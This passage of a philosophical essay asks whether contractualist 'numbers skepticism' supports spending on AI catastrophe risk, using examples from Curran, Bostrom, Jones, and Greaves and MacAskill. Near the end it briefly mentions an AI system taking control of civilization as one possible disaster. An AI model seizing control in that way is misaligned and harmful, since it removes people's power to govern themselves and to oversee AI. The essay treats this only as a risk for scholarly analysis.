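| Fund the research | 99.99995% | 0.00005% | 50 |

The research has a 1 in 2 million chance of saving the whole country and will otherwise save nobody. AI does not kill 50 or 100 citizens in any possible outcome, so Curran counts 100 million claims against death, but discounts each by 99.99995%, the chance that the research makes no difference. The patients' claims need hardly any discount, because the treatment will almost certainly save them. A pairwise comparison favors the patients by the same huge margin as before.

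Curran explains why the way deaths are grouped matters so much by asking what Arthur could say to the patients if he let them die. In the independent variant, he could tell them that he expected about fifty other people to die if he helped them, but in the original, he is almost certain that helping them would have led to no deaths. Curran concludes that "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves", and that they matter as a guide to what will actually happen.

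Even when risks are independent, the expected number of deaths may be a poor guide to the actual number. In the first mining case, the risk that the safety work would remove is expected to kill two miners, but Rüger calculates that the chance of exactly two deaths is about 27%, and the chance of at least two is about 60%. With so few people, even someone who judges ex post should hesitate to treat the choice as one life against two.

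Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, also denies that contractualists must treat equal expected deaths alike. In the paper's example, you must either fire once at someone with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Both options carry the same risk of a death. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people and the box may contain nobody. This reasoning would not count against Arthur's citizens, who all exist, as does the person facing the revolver.

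Curran's explanation is also easier to accept from the patients' point of view than from the citizens'. A citizen's risk is the same in both variants, so she could fairly ask why her protection should depend on whether her neighbors would die in the same event.

### Larger risks and later discounts

One objection to Curran's argument is that the dangers that worry people may be much more likely than one in a million. Curran replies that the argument depends on how much a donor can reduce a risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and Arthur could reduce it only to 9.99995%, each citizen would gain exactly as much as in the original example. But people who face a 10% risk have much worse prospects to begin with, and some theories give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. Curran leaves open how much difference that would make.

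The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it does not show that the available cuts are always tiny. Curran expects them to be small because nobody can control the very far future with much certainty. That reason does not apply to a danger in the next few years, which a government or an AI company might be able to reduce far more than a single donor could.

The other objection is that Curran discounts each citizen's claim for improbability before comparing it with a patient's. If Arthur compared the claims first, he would find that a citizen who dies in a catastrophe loses as much as a patient who dies of an illness. Partially aggregative theories could then let the citizens' claims add up before discounting them, and the total would outweigh the patients' claims.

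Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over a remote island where one person lives. The path would make many flights much shorter, but there is a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If we compared a death with a delay before taking the probability into account, the islander's claim would outweigh the passengers' claims however small the risk was, and we could never open the route. Barbara Fried argued more broadly in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that principles against aggregation would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct, since nearly everything we do puts somebody at some risk.

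Chappell questioned the discounting itself in a comment on the *Summary*. In the end either 100 million people die or nobody does, so he wondered why a judgment made ex post should involve probabilities at all. The reply was that Arthur has to choose before he knows the outcome, so he couldn't use a theory that required him to wait and see who had a complaint.

The flight path case is a good reason to take probability into account at some point before deciding. It is a weaker reason to think that a one in two million chance of saving 100 million people should count for no more than the same chance of saving one. Someone who counts numbers can also justify opening the flight path, by weighing the islander's small risk against the time saved.

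### Flood walls

The argument is not specific to AI. Curran concedes that it very plausibly counts against many things governments already do, including work to reduce the risk of natural disasters. Some readers will take this as further evidence that theories without aggregation are unworkable. Curran still finds it plausible that a bystander must stop the train that would kill the man on the track, and also that we are at least permitted to work on catastrophic risks, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently accommodate both claims.

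The drawback is easiest to see when a government faces the same choice many times. Suppose a country has 10,000 towns of 10,000 people, and each town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would kill everyone in it. A wall for one town costs as much as treating one patient who would otherwise die. Each wall would save ten lives in expectation, but it would lower each resident's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Officials who compare claims in pairs and consider one town at a time will choose the patient every time. They will save 10,000 patients, but if the floods are independent, they can expect floods in about ten towns to kill about 100,000 people.

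If the officials considered all the walls together and judged ex post, they would reach a different result. At least one town will almost certainly flood, so some people will almost certainly die for lack of a wall. Their claims would be about as strong as the patients'. A skeptic who judges ex post therefore has to say whether to assess each wall separately or the whole program at once, and how the walls are grouped may depend only on how the government writes its budget.

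Public health officials face less extreme versions of this choice. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a tension that Geoffrey Rose identified between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many of these cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick disputes Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler's view that the equal worth of all lives leaves no moral basis for favoring known patients over the unknown people whom prevention would save. But if the patients' priority rests on the strength of their individual claims, it does not depend on how many infections prevention would avert, so it needs some limit like the one he accepted for the larger mine.

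### Bednets and one expensive patient

*If contractualism, then AMF* applies the ex ante view to charitable giving. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator wrote the paper for Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to do the most good. They argue that, for a contractualist, giving to AMF or a similar charity is generally better than trying to reduce the risk of human extinction.

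Their argument has three steps. First, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. Second, they should likewise reduce a few people's large risks of a harm rather than any number of people's tiny risks of the same harm. In the post's example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or all the others'. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but Amy's claim is so much stronger than anyone else's that she should probably come first. Third, a donation for bednets reduces some people's risk of death by much more than a donation to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

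The third step depends on how likely AI is to kill people now alive and how much a donor can reduce that risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that if both figures are high enough, work on AI "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". Fischer and his collaborator doubt that most people's estimates are that high. They note that people often assume a project might lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

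Critics attacked the argument from the other direction in comments on *If Contractualism, Then AMF*. One imagined that a billion dollars could either cure Mary, who will otherwise certainly die of a rare disease, or buy more than 300 million bednets. The commenter guessed that a net might lower the risk of death by 0.3 percentage points for some unusually vulnerable people, and by less for most. Together the nets might save hundreds of thousands of lives, but no recipient's claim would be nearly as strong as Mary's, so a contractualist who rejects aggregation should cure Mary.

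In another commenter's example, one missile will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and a second will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. You can shoot down only one. The ex ante view favors saving Bob, since each city resident has only a tiny chance of being among the 1,000. Unlike the AI research, shooting down the second missile is certain to save 1,000 people, and only their identities are unknown.

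A third criticism concerned the search for good charities. Suppose you are about to help A for certain, but first investigate whether B or C would be a better choice. A's chance of help might fall from 100% to one in three, and B and C would each gain a one-in-three chance, which is less than A loses. On a strict ex ante view, you should therefore not investigate, even though donors need such research to find charities like AMF.

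Fischer replied that every moral theory has some horrible implications, and that he found this one "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thought the ex ante view captures the compelling idea that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable. He also suggested that people have weaker claims to very expensive help, which would count against Mary. He mainly wanted to show that someone who gives this kind of theory any credence should probably not spend everything on preventing extinction.

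The criticism weakens that modest conclusion less than it weakens the claim in the title. Mary's case suggests that a strict contractualist would often choose costly help for known individuals over bednets. But it doesn't support Arthur's research, because the contractualist would choose Mary's cure over that too.

### Ten patients nobody can name

The verdict for the patients depends on Arthur knowing who they are. Suppose instead that ten of the same 100 million citizens will develop the fatal illness, nobody knows which ten, and Arthur must commit his money now. Curran does not consider this version, so the following figures extend the example. Each citizen's risk from the illness is 10 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 million.

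| Risk to each citizen, per 10 million | If Arthur funds the treatment | If Arthur funds the research |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10 | 5 |
| Untreated illness | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

As far as anyone can tell, every citizen now has better prospects if Arthur funds the research, including the ten who will fall ill. On the ex ante view, he should therefore now fund the research rather than the treatment, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require adding up different people's claims. Barnett's argument about the six people and the two islands works the same way. The research would remain better for everyone as long as fewer than 50 unknown citizens were going to develop the illness. At 50, the expected deaths are equal.

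The ex post view still supports the treatment, because ten people will certainly die without it, whoever they are, while the research will almost certainly save nobody. Someone who judges ex post and rejects aggregation must therefore choose the option that gives every citizen worse prospects. Curran acknowledges that ex post theories conflict here with an extremely plausible principle, and mentions this conflict as a reason for people concerned about the far future to be uncomfortable with such theories.

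Several philosophers think the ex ante view's verdict depends too much on whether we know who would be harmed. In one of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either kill the person in the last box or permanently disfigure the other 25, which would lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if you sacrifice the person in the last box and 9.52 if you don't. On the ex ante view, you should then let that person die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

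Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, describes a similar problem with a vaccine. Without the vaccine, everyone in a population will lose a finger. The vaccine protects everyone except ten people with a certain gene, whom it will kill, and nobody knows who they are. The ex ante view favors vaccinating everyone if the population is large enough, but would forbid it if the ten were known. Ossenkopp argues that the view leaves out a conflict of interest between the ten and everyone else, and proposes a version that accounts for how people's outcomes depend on one another.

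These objections are weaker against funding Arthur's research. The hostages and the vaccinated inhabitants escape a harm much smaller than death, and somebody dies as a result. Arthur's citizens would exchange one risk of death for a smaller one.

Steuwer argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that we should discount people's claims when their objective risk is small, but not because of our own ignorance. On this view, it matters whether the ten already carry the illness. If they do, they are certain to die without treatment, and not knowing their names should not weaken their claims. If who falls ill is still a matter of chance, each citizen has only a small objective risk. But Arthur would need to know the objective risk of an AI catastrophe, and his one in a million may mostly reflect how little anyone knows.

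A blood test would also create a problem for the ordinary ex ante view. Under that view, Arthur should fund the research today, but once the test identified the ten patients, he would have to switch back to the treatment if he still had the money. He could predict this before the test, because he would switch whichever ten patients it identified. He would therefore have a reason to spend the money before the results arrived.

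### A cut of one percentage point

We can extend Curran's example again by supposing that the research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. This raises the expected deaths averted from 50 to a million. Both views that reject aggregation still favor the ten known patients. Ex ante, each patient's chance of survival rises by about 100 percentage points, and each citizen's rises by one. Ex post, Arthur has to discount every citizen's claim by 99%, because there is still only a 1% chance that the research will make the difference.

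The results change more if the alternative is bednets. Suppose Arthur could buy 10,000 nets, each lowering one person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, the commenter's guess for the most vulnerable recipients. That would save about 30 lives. A citizen now gains more from the research than anyone gains from a net, so the ex ante view favors the research. The ex post view still favors the nets, because they will almost certainly save somebody.

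| Arthur's alternatives | Fewer expected deaths | Ex ante, without aggregation | Ex post, without aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known patients, or a cut of 5 in 10 million | Research | Patients | Patients |
| Ten unknown patients, or a cut of 5 in 10 million | Research | Research | Patients |
| Ten known patients, or a cut of one percentage point | Research | Patients | Patients |
| Ten unknown patients, or a cut of one percentage point | Research | Research | Patients |
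| 10,000 bednets, or a cut of one percentage point | Research | Research | Bednets |

Making the cut 20,000 times larger does not change the verdict in either choice involving the patients. On the ex ante view, the research would take priority over ten known patients only if it lowered each citizen's risk by nearly 100 percentage points, which is possible only if the catastrophe is almost certain without the research. A cut of slightly more than 0.3 percentage points is enough for the research to take priority over the bednets.

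## Extinction risk counted only in people now alive

If an AI system were certain to kill everyone next month, treating Arthur's ten patients would give them only one more month of life. Someone who could stop the system without making anyone worse off would face a no-conflict case, because nobody would have a claim against stopping it. Otsuka's skeptic therefore agrees with people who count numbers that this person must stop it, and she can do so without believing that eight billion deaths are worse than one.

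The same is true of a smaller risk. A free safety measure that lowered everyone's chance of dying from 2% to 1% would improve every living person's prospects, and nobody could object to it. This argument doesn't depend on counting people who are not yet born.

But safety measures cost money that could pay for somebody's treatment. They may also slow AI progress, and some people may die waiting for cures that faster progress would have brought. In both cases the claims of living people conflict again.

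### What Americans would pay for safety

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

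Their case for spending has four steps:

1. A set of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the measures would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
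3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Counting only those people leaves a benefit of about $517 billion.

The first step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim vivid but adds no evidence for it. If the measures lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, they would cost more than they were worth. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, since Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion.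 By their method, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The $7 million is called the value of a statistical life, and it comes from what people will pay to make themselves slightly safer. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley therefore start from what individuals would pay for their own safety and add up those amounts across the population.

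A numbers skeptic may be able to accept the conclusion without adding up benefits across people. If the cost of the measures were split equally, each American would pay about $1,210 for a benefit worth about $1,960, so everyone would gain if they all valued safety at this rate. But people differ. Someone with little money may have more urgent uses for $1,210, and someone who will die of cancer next year would be paying to remove a risk she will mostly not live to face. If the government took the money from her treatment instead of from taxes, she would have a much stronger claim than anyone the measures protect.

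### One person's budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a representative person who cares only about her own life and divides her income between consumption and AI safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The chance that it does is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

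Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. *N* people each spend *x*, and everyone's spending protects everyone. The representative person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption. At that point

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. She should therefore spend nearly 2% of her income on safety.

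Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

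Nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys, so the 15.8% is an illustration. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is more convincing. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. This supports spending a lot if the spending works, which remains uncertain.

If the representative person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending in Jones's main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Concern for her own life alone accounts for more than half of the higher figure.

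This model doesn't add one person's life to another's. If everyone were like the representative person, everyone would vote for the same budget, much as Taurek's ship owners would all vote to save the larger group. But the representative person is never already dying, and someone who is dying might vote against that budget.

### Cures as well as dangers

Jones had earlier asked, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In the paper's model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. With a standard assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the largest acceptable risk is 29%.

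The difference is so large because a rich person gains little from more money but a great deal from another century of life. Longer lives are also "in the same units" as extinction risk. As Jones (2025) put it in lecture slides, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

This model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, including people born later, unlike the model of one person's budget. Jones noted that it treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also judge outcomes by total welfare but emphasize caution. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk could not fall to zero.

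The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves future generations out entirely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great medical advance everyone now alive will eventually die too. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

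(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

A patient can consent to risky surgery for herself, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Bostrom's simple comparison avoids a conflict between people's interests only if it favors launching for everyone. If success would add 1,400 years to each life and the risk is moderate, everyone can expect to gain, including children. If success would add only 20 years, then by this comparison someone with one year left should accept a risk of up to 95%, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%.

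Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the formula, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would then be as acceptable as one that was certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, because average life expectancy is the same. But if you could name the 90% in advance, they would lose their lives and gain nothing, so the average would not justify the launch to them.

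### How long to wait

Bostrom's main question is when to launch, since safety research may lower the risk over time. If the initial risk is *p₀* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

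In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months. An initial risk of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years, and one of 5% justifies no delay. Giving less weight to years far in the future generally lengthens the wait when life after the launch is no better than life now. At a 3% yearly discount, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

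These results are for an average person. The formula gives quite different answers for people with more or less time left.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 40 | 8 months |
| 60 | 4 years |

Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would favor an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He also considers the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life and gains little from more, which would favor a later launch. He rejects this view because superintelligence might restore old people's health.

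The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.75%. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but for a delay of a few years the lower figure is more accurate, and using it strengthens the case for waiting longer.

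Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn most about safety by studying the actual system. He warns that badly designed pauses could do harm, and that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

### Who presses the argument for speed

Olle Häggström, in contrast, sees Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he rejects the argument as one of the living people it is supposed to help.

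The argument for speed also comes up in discussions with AI companies. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), interviewer John Collison suggested that the big risk might be slowing progress and missing its benefits. Amodei replied that he understood what was at stake because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

A year later, Amodei (2026) still predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On November 30, 2026, he wrote that a complete pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

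Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. The opinion piece *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* also puts caution ahead of cures, on the grounds that AI's effects reach far beyond medicine.

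Amodei and Lifland could agree about how much a patient's life matters and still disagree about a pause, because they have different expectations about how long safety research will take and whether other countries would slow down too.

### The price of a year

A rough calculation can show how much a year's delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives a 2026 world population of about 8.3 billion and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, or about 64 million deaths in the year. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) uses the same United Nations projections and gives 63.6 million.

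Suppose, very generously, that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 64 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *c*, it saves *c* × 8.3 billion lives in expectation. The two are equal when

*c* = 64 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.77 percentage points

If deaths simply add up, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. A fall from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a fall to 9.5% would not. If AI would do less for medicine, a smaller reduction would be enough.

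| Share of the year's deaths that AI would have prevented | Lives lost through a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 million | 0.77 points |
| Half | 32 million | 0.39 points |
| One-tenth | 6.4 million | 0.077 points |

The deaths caused by a delay may happen years after it. If AI would take ten years to cure most diseases, starting a year later could delay the cures by a year, and the people who die as a result would be those who fall ill near the end of that longer wait.

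If AI cures diseases but does not reverse aging, counting years of life instead of deaths favors delay more strongly. Suppose each person who dies during the delay would have gained ten more years, while an average person would lose 40 years in an extinction. The delay then has to reduce the risk by only a quarter as much as when counting deaths, or about 0.19 percentage points.

The calculation also limits how long someone who counts only people now alive should be willing to wait. If the risk is 10% and each year of delay must reduce it by at least 0.77 percentage points, the delay can last at most 13 years, even if it eliminates the risk. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the limit is ten times as long, although most people now alive would have died by then.

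### When the strongest claim is a patient's

Because the size of the population cancels out of the calculation, a person with an average risk of dying this year would reach the same answer by thinking only of herself. But many people's risk is far from average, which is a problem for a skeptic.

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and waiting a year would lower that to 8%. Nora will die this year of a disease that superintelligence would cure immediately. Theo is healthy and in no other danger.

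| | Chance of survival if we launch now | Chance of survival if we wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90% | 0% |
| Theo | 90% | 92% |

Even if Nora's disease is one of many and AI would have prevented all 64 million deaths, waiting leads to about 107 million fewer expected deaths than launching now, so someone who adds up deaths should wait. But waiting lowers Nora's chance of survival by 90 percentage points and raises Theo's by only two. If we compare claims only in pairs, Nora's claim is stronger than that of Theo or anyone in his position, and we should launch. Judging ex post doesn't help Theo either, because his claim is then discounted by 98%.

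The result is more extreme if a year's delay would remove the danger completely. Delay would then raise Theo's chance of survival by the full risk of extinction, while Nora would lose whatever chance she had of surviving the launch. Her claim is stronger whenever that risk is below 50%. Pairwise comparison would therefore favor launching immediately even at a 49% risk, which means about four billion expected deaths.

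Few people could accept that, and a skeptic has some ways to resist. Nora is not certain to get a cure this year, and if her chance of getting one in time were less than about 2%, Theo's claim in the first example would be stronger than hers. On Amodei's forecast of five to ten years, many of the people who would die because of a delay are not yet ill, and nobody can identify them. If everyone had an equal chance of being one of them, waiting would be right on the ex ante view whenever the delay lowered the risk by more than 0.77 points, the same threshold as when deaths are added up. But the chances are not equal, because old people know that they are much more likely than young people to die soon.

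A skeptic could also appeal to Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them. If we wait, Nora dies of her illness, but if we launch and the system kills Theo, we have helped to kill him. A strict duty not to endanger people could forbid the launch even though Nora has more to gain from it than Theo has to lose. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on numbers skepticism, so people who count numbers can accept it too.

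Numbers skepticism does not always favor people whom AI already harms. If the same engineers could either fix biased hiring software or speed up Nora's cure enough to save her, Otsuka's skeptic would choose the cure, no matter how many people the software treats unfairly.

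## Future people and very large totals

Human extinction could kill, at most, all of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive. Many philosophers think the loss would be far greater, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. They base an argument for reducing AI risk on this larger loss, which makes almost any rescue of living people look small by comparison.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that peace is best and that the war that kills everyone is worst. As Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Parfit claimed that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

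Parfit counted humanity's future as part of what a war with no survivors would destroy. If some people survived, they could rebuild, and humanity might then last for a very long time. If you count only deaths, Parfit seems to be wrong, because with today's population the war with survivors would kill about 8.2 billion people and the war with no survivors would kill only about 83 million more.

### Putting numbers on the future

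In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. He concluded that, for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying that settlement by more than ten million years. He later calculated delays of a few months or years for people now alive, which are trivial on this scale.

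He gave a more cautious version in 2013. Suppose humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time, each living for 100 years. Then 10¹⁶ people are still to come. If we lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, the expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

which is 100 million.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill developed the argument in much more detail. The paper later appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection Greaves co-edited. Strong longtermism is the view that, in many of the decisions we face, the most important feature of our choices is their effect on the very long-run future. Greaves and MacAskill defend it as a claim about both which options are best and what we ought to do.

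They borrow estimates of how many people could still live in several possible futures. Some of these futures include digital people, meaning conscious computer programs whose lives matter as much as ours.

| Where people live | Future lives without digital people | Future lives with digital people |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

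Nobody knows which future is likely, but the largest ones account for most of the expected number of future people, even if they are very improbable. Suppose you expect ten billion people per century for a million years, or 10¹⁴ people in total. If you then assign a 1% chance to a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises about a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 trillion would save ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive.

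They also test the argument on two much lower figures, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, and compare what $100 could achieve.

| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10¹⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ are to come | If 10²⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, counting only lives saved soon | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
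| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic prevention do less good than bednets, while AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. So the argument can work without assuming space settlement or digital people, but only if the figures for AI are roughly right. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They think both figures are very conservative, but they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much good AI safety work does.

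### What the argument assumes

The argument from extinction has four main premises:

- **Lives add up.** Many people's losses together can outweigh one person's loss, however small each person's share of the total.
- **Lives that never begin count as losses.** Preventing a good life from starting makes things worse, much as ending one does.
- **The future is large.** Many more people may live after us than are alive today.
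- **We can affect it.** Some of the things we do now change the chance that those people will exist.

A numbers skeptic has to reject only the premise that lives add up. She can accept that humanity might last a billion years, that AI might end it, and even that each person who never exists has missed something. She can also rank Parfit's three outcomes in the usual order, because each war is worse for the people it kills and better for nobody, so the ranking involves no conflict between people. But she cannot agree that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because that would mean comparing totals.

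Greaves and MacAskill also multiply each possible gain by its probability, and people who count lives may still object to that. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think it is permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They reply that refusing such gambles also has strange consequences, and that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is larger than some risks people wear seat belts to avoid. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about a single donor, whose $10,000 might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

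### People who never exist

Suppose everyone now alive decided not to have children and then lived a long and happy life. Humanity would die out, but nobody would die early. If this would be a terrible loss, it is hard to say who would suffer it.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued on contractualist grounds that causing extinction would be wrong because of what it does to people who exist, not because it prevents others from existing. On this view, people who die in a catastrophe can reasonably object to a principle that permits it, as can those who live through humanity's last days in pain or despair. Someone who is never conceived cannot object, because there is no such person.

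Frick reached a partly similar view in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He denied that we have a reason to create happy people for their own sake, but thought that humanity itself is valuable and that we have a reason to preserve it. That would explain why the childless ending seems sad even though nobody has a complaint. But this reason need not grow with the number of people who would have lived. It might be equally strong whether ten billion or 10²⁴ people were still to come, so it cannot replace the premise that each missing life is a separate loss.

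A person can accept this objection without accepting numbers skepticism, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because defenders of both often talk about individual claims.

| | Lives that never begin are losses | Lives that never begin are not losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers count** | Extinction costs 8.3 billion lives and perhaps 10²⁴ more | Extinction costs 8.3 billion lives |
| **Numbers do not count** | Each missing person has a claim, but the claims do not combine | Only people who will exist have claims, and the claims do not combine |

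Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about creating people, so they also point to AI disasters after which a large population still exists. An AI system might take control of civilization, or a dictator might use one to stay in power indefinitely and enforce a single ideology. Billions or trillions of people could live under such a regime, and safer AI might give them better lives. We can care about people who will exist anyway without believing that someone who is never conceived has a complaint. But the numbers skeptic's objection still applies, because the argument for putting these people first depends on how many of them there are.

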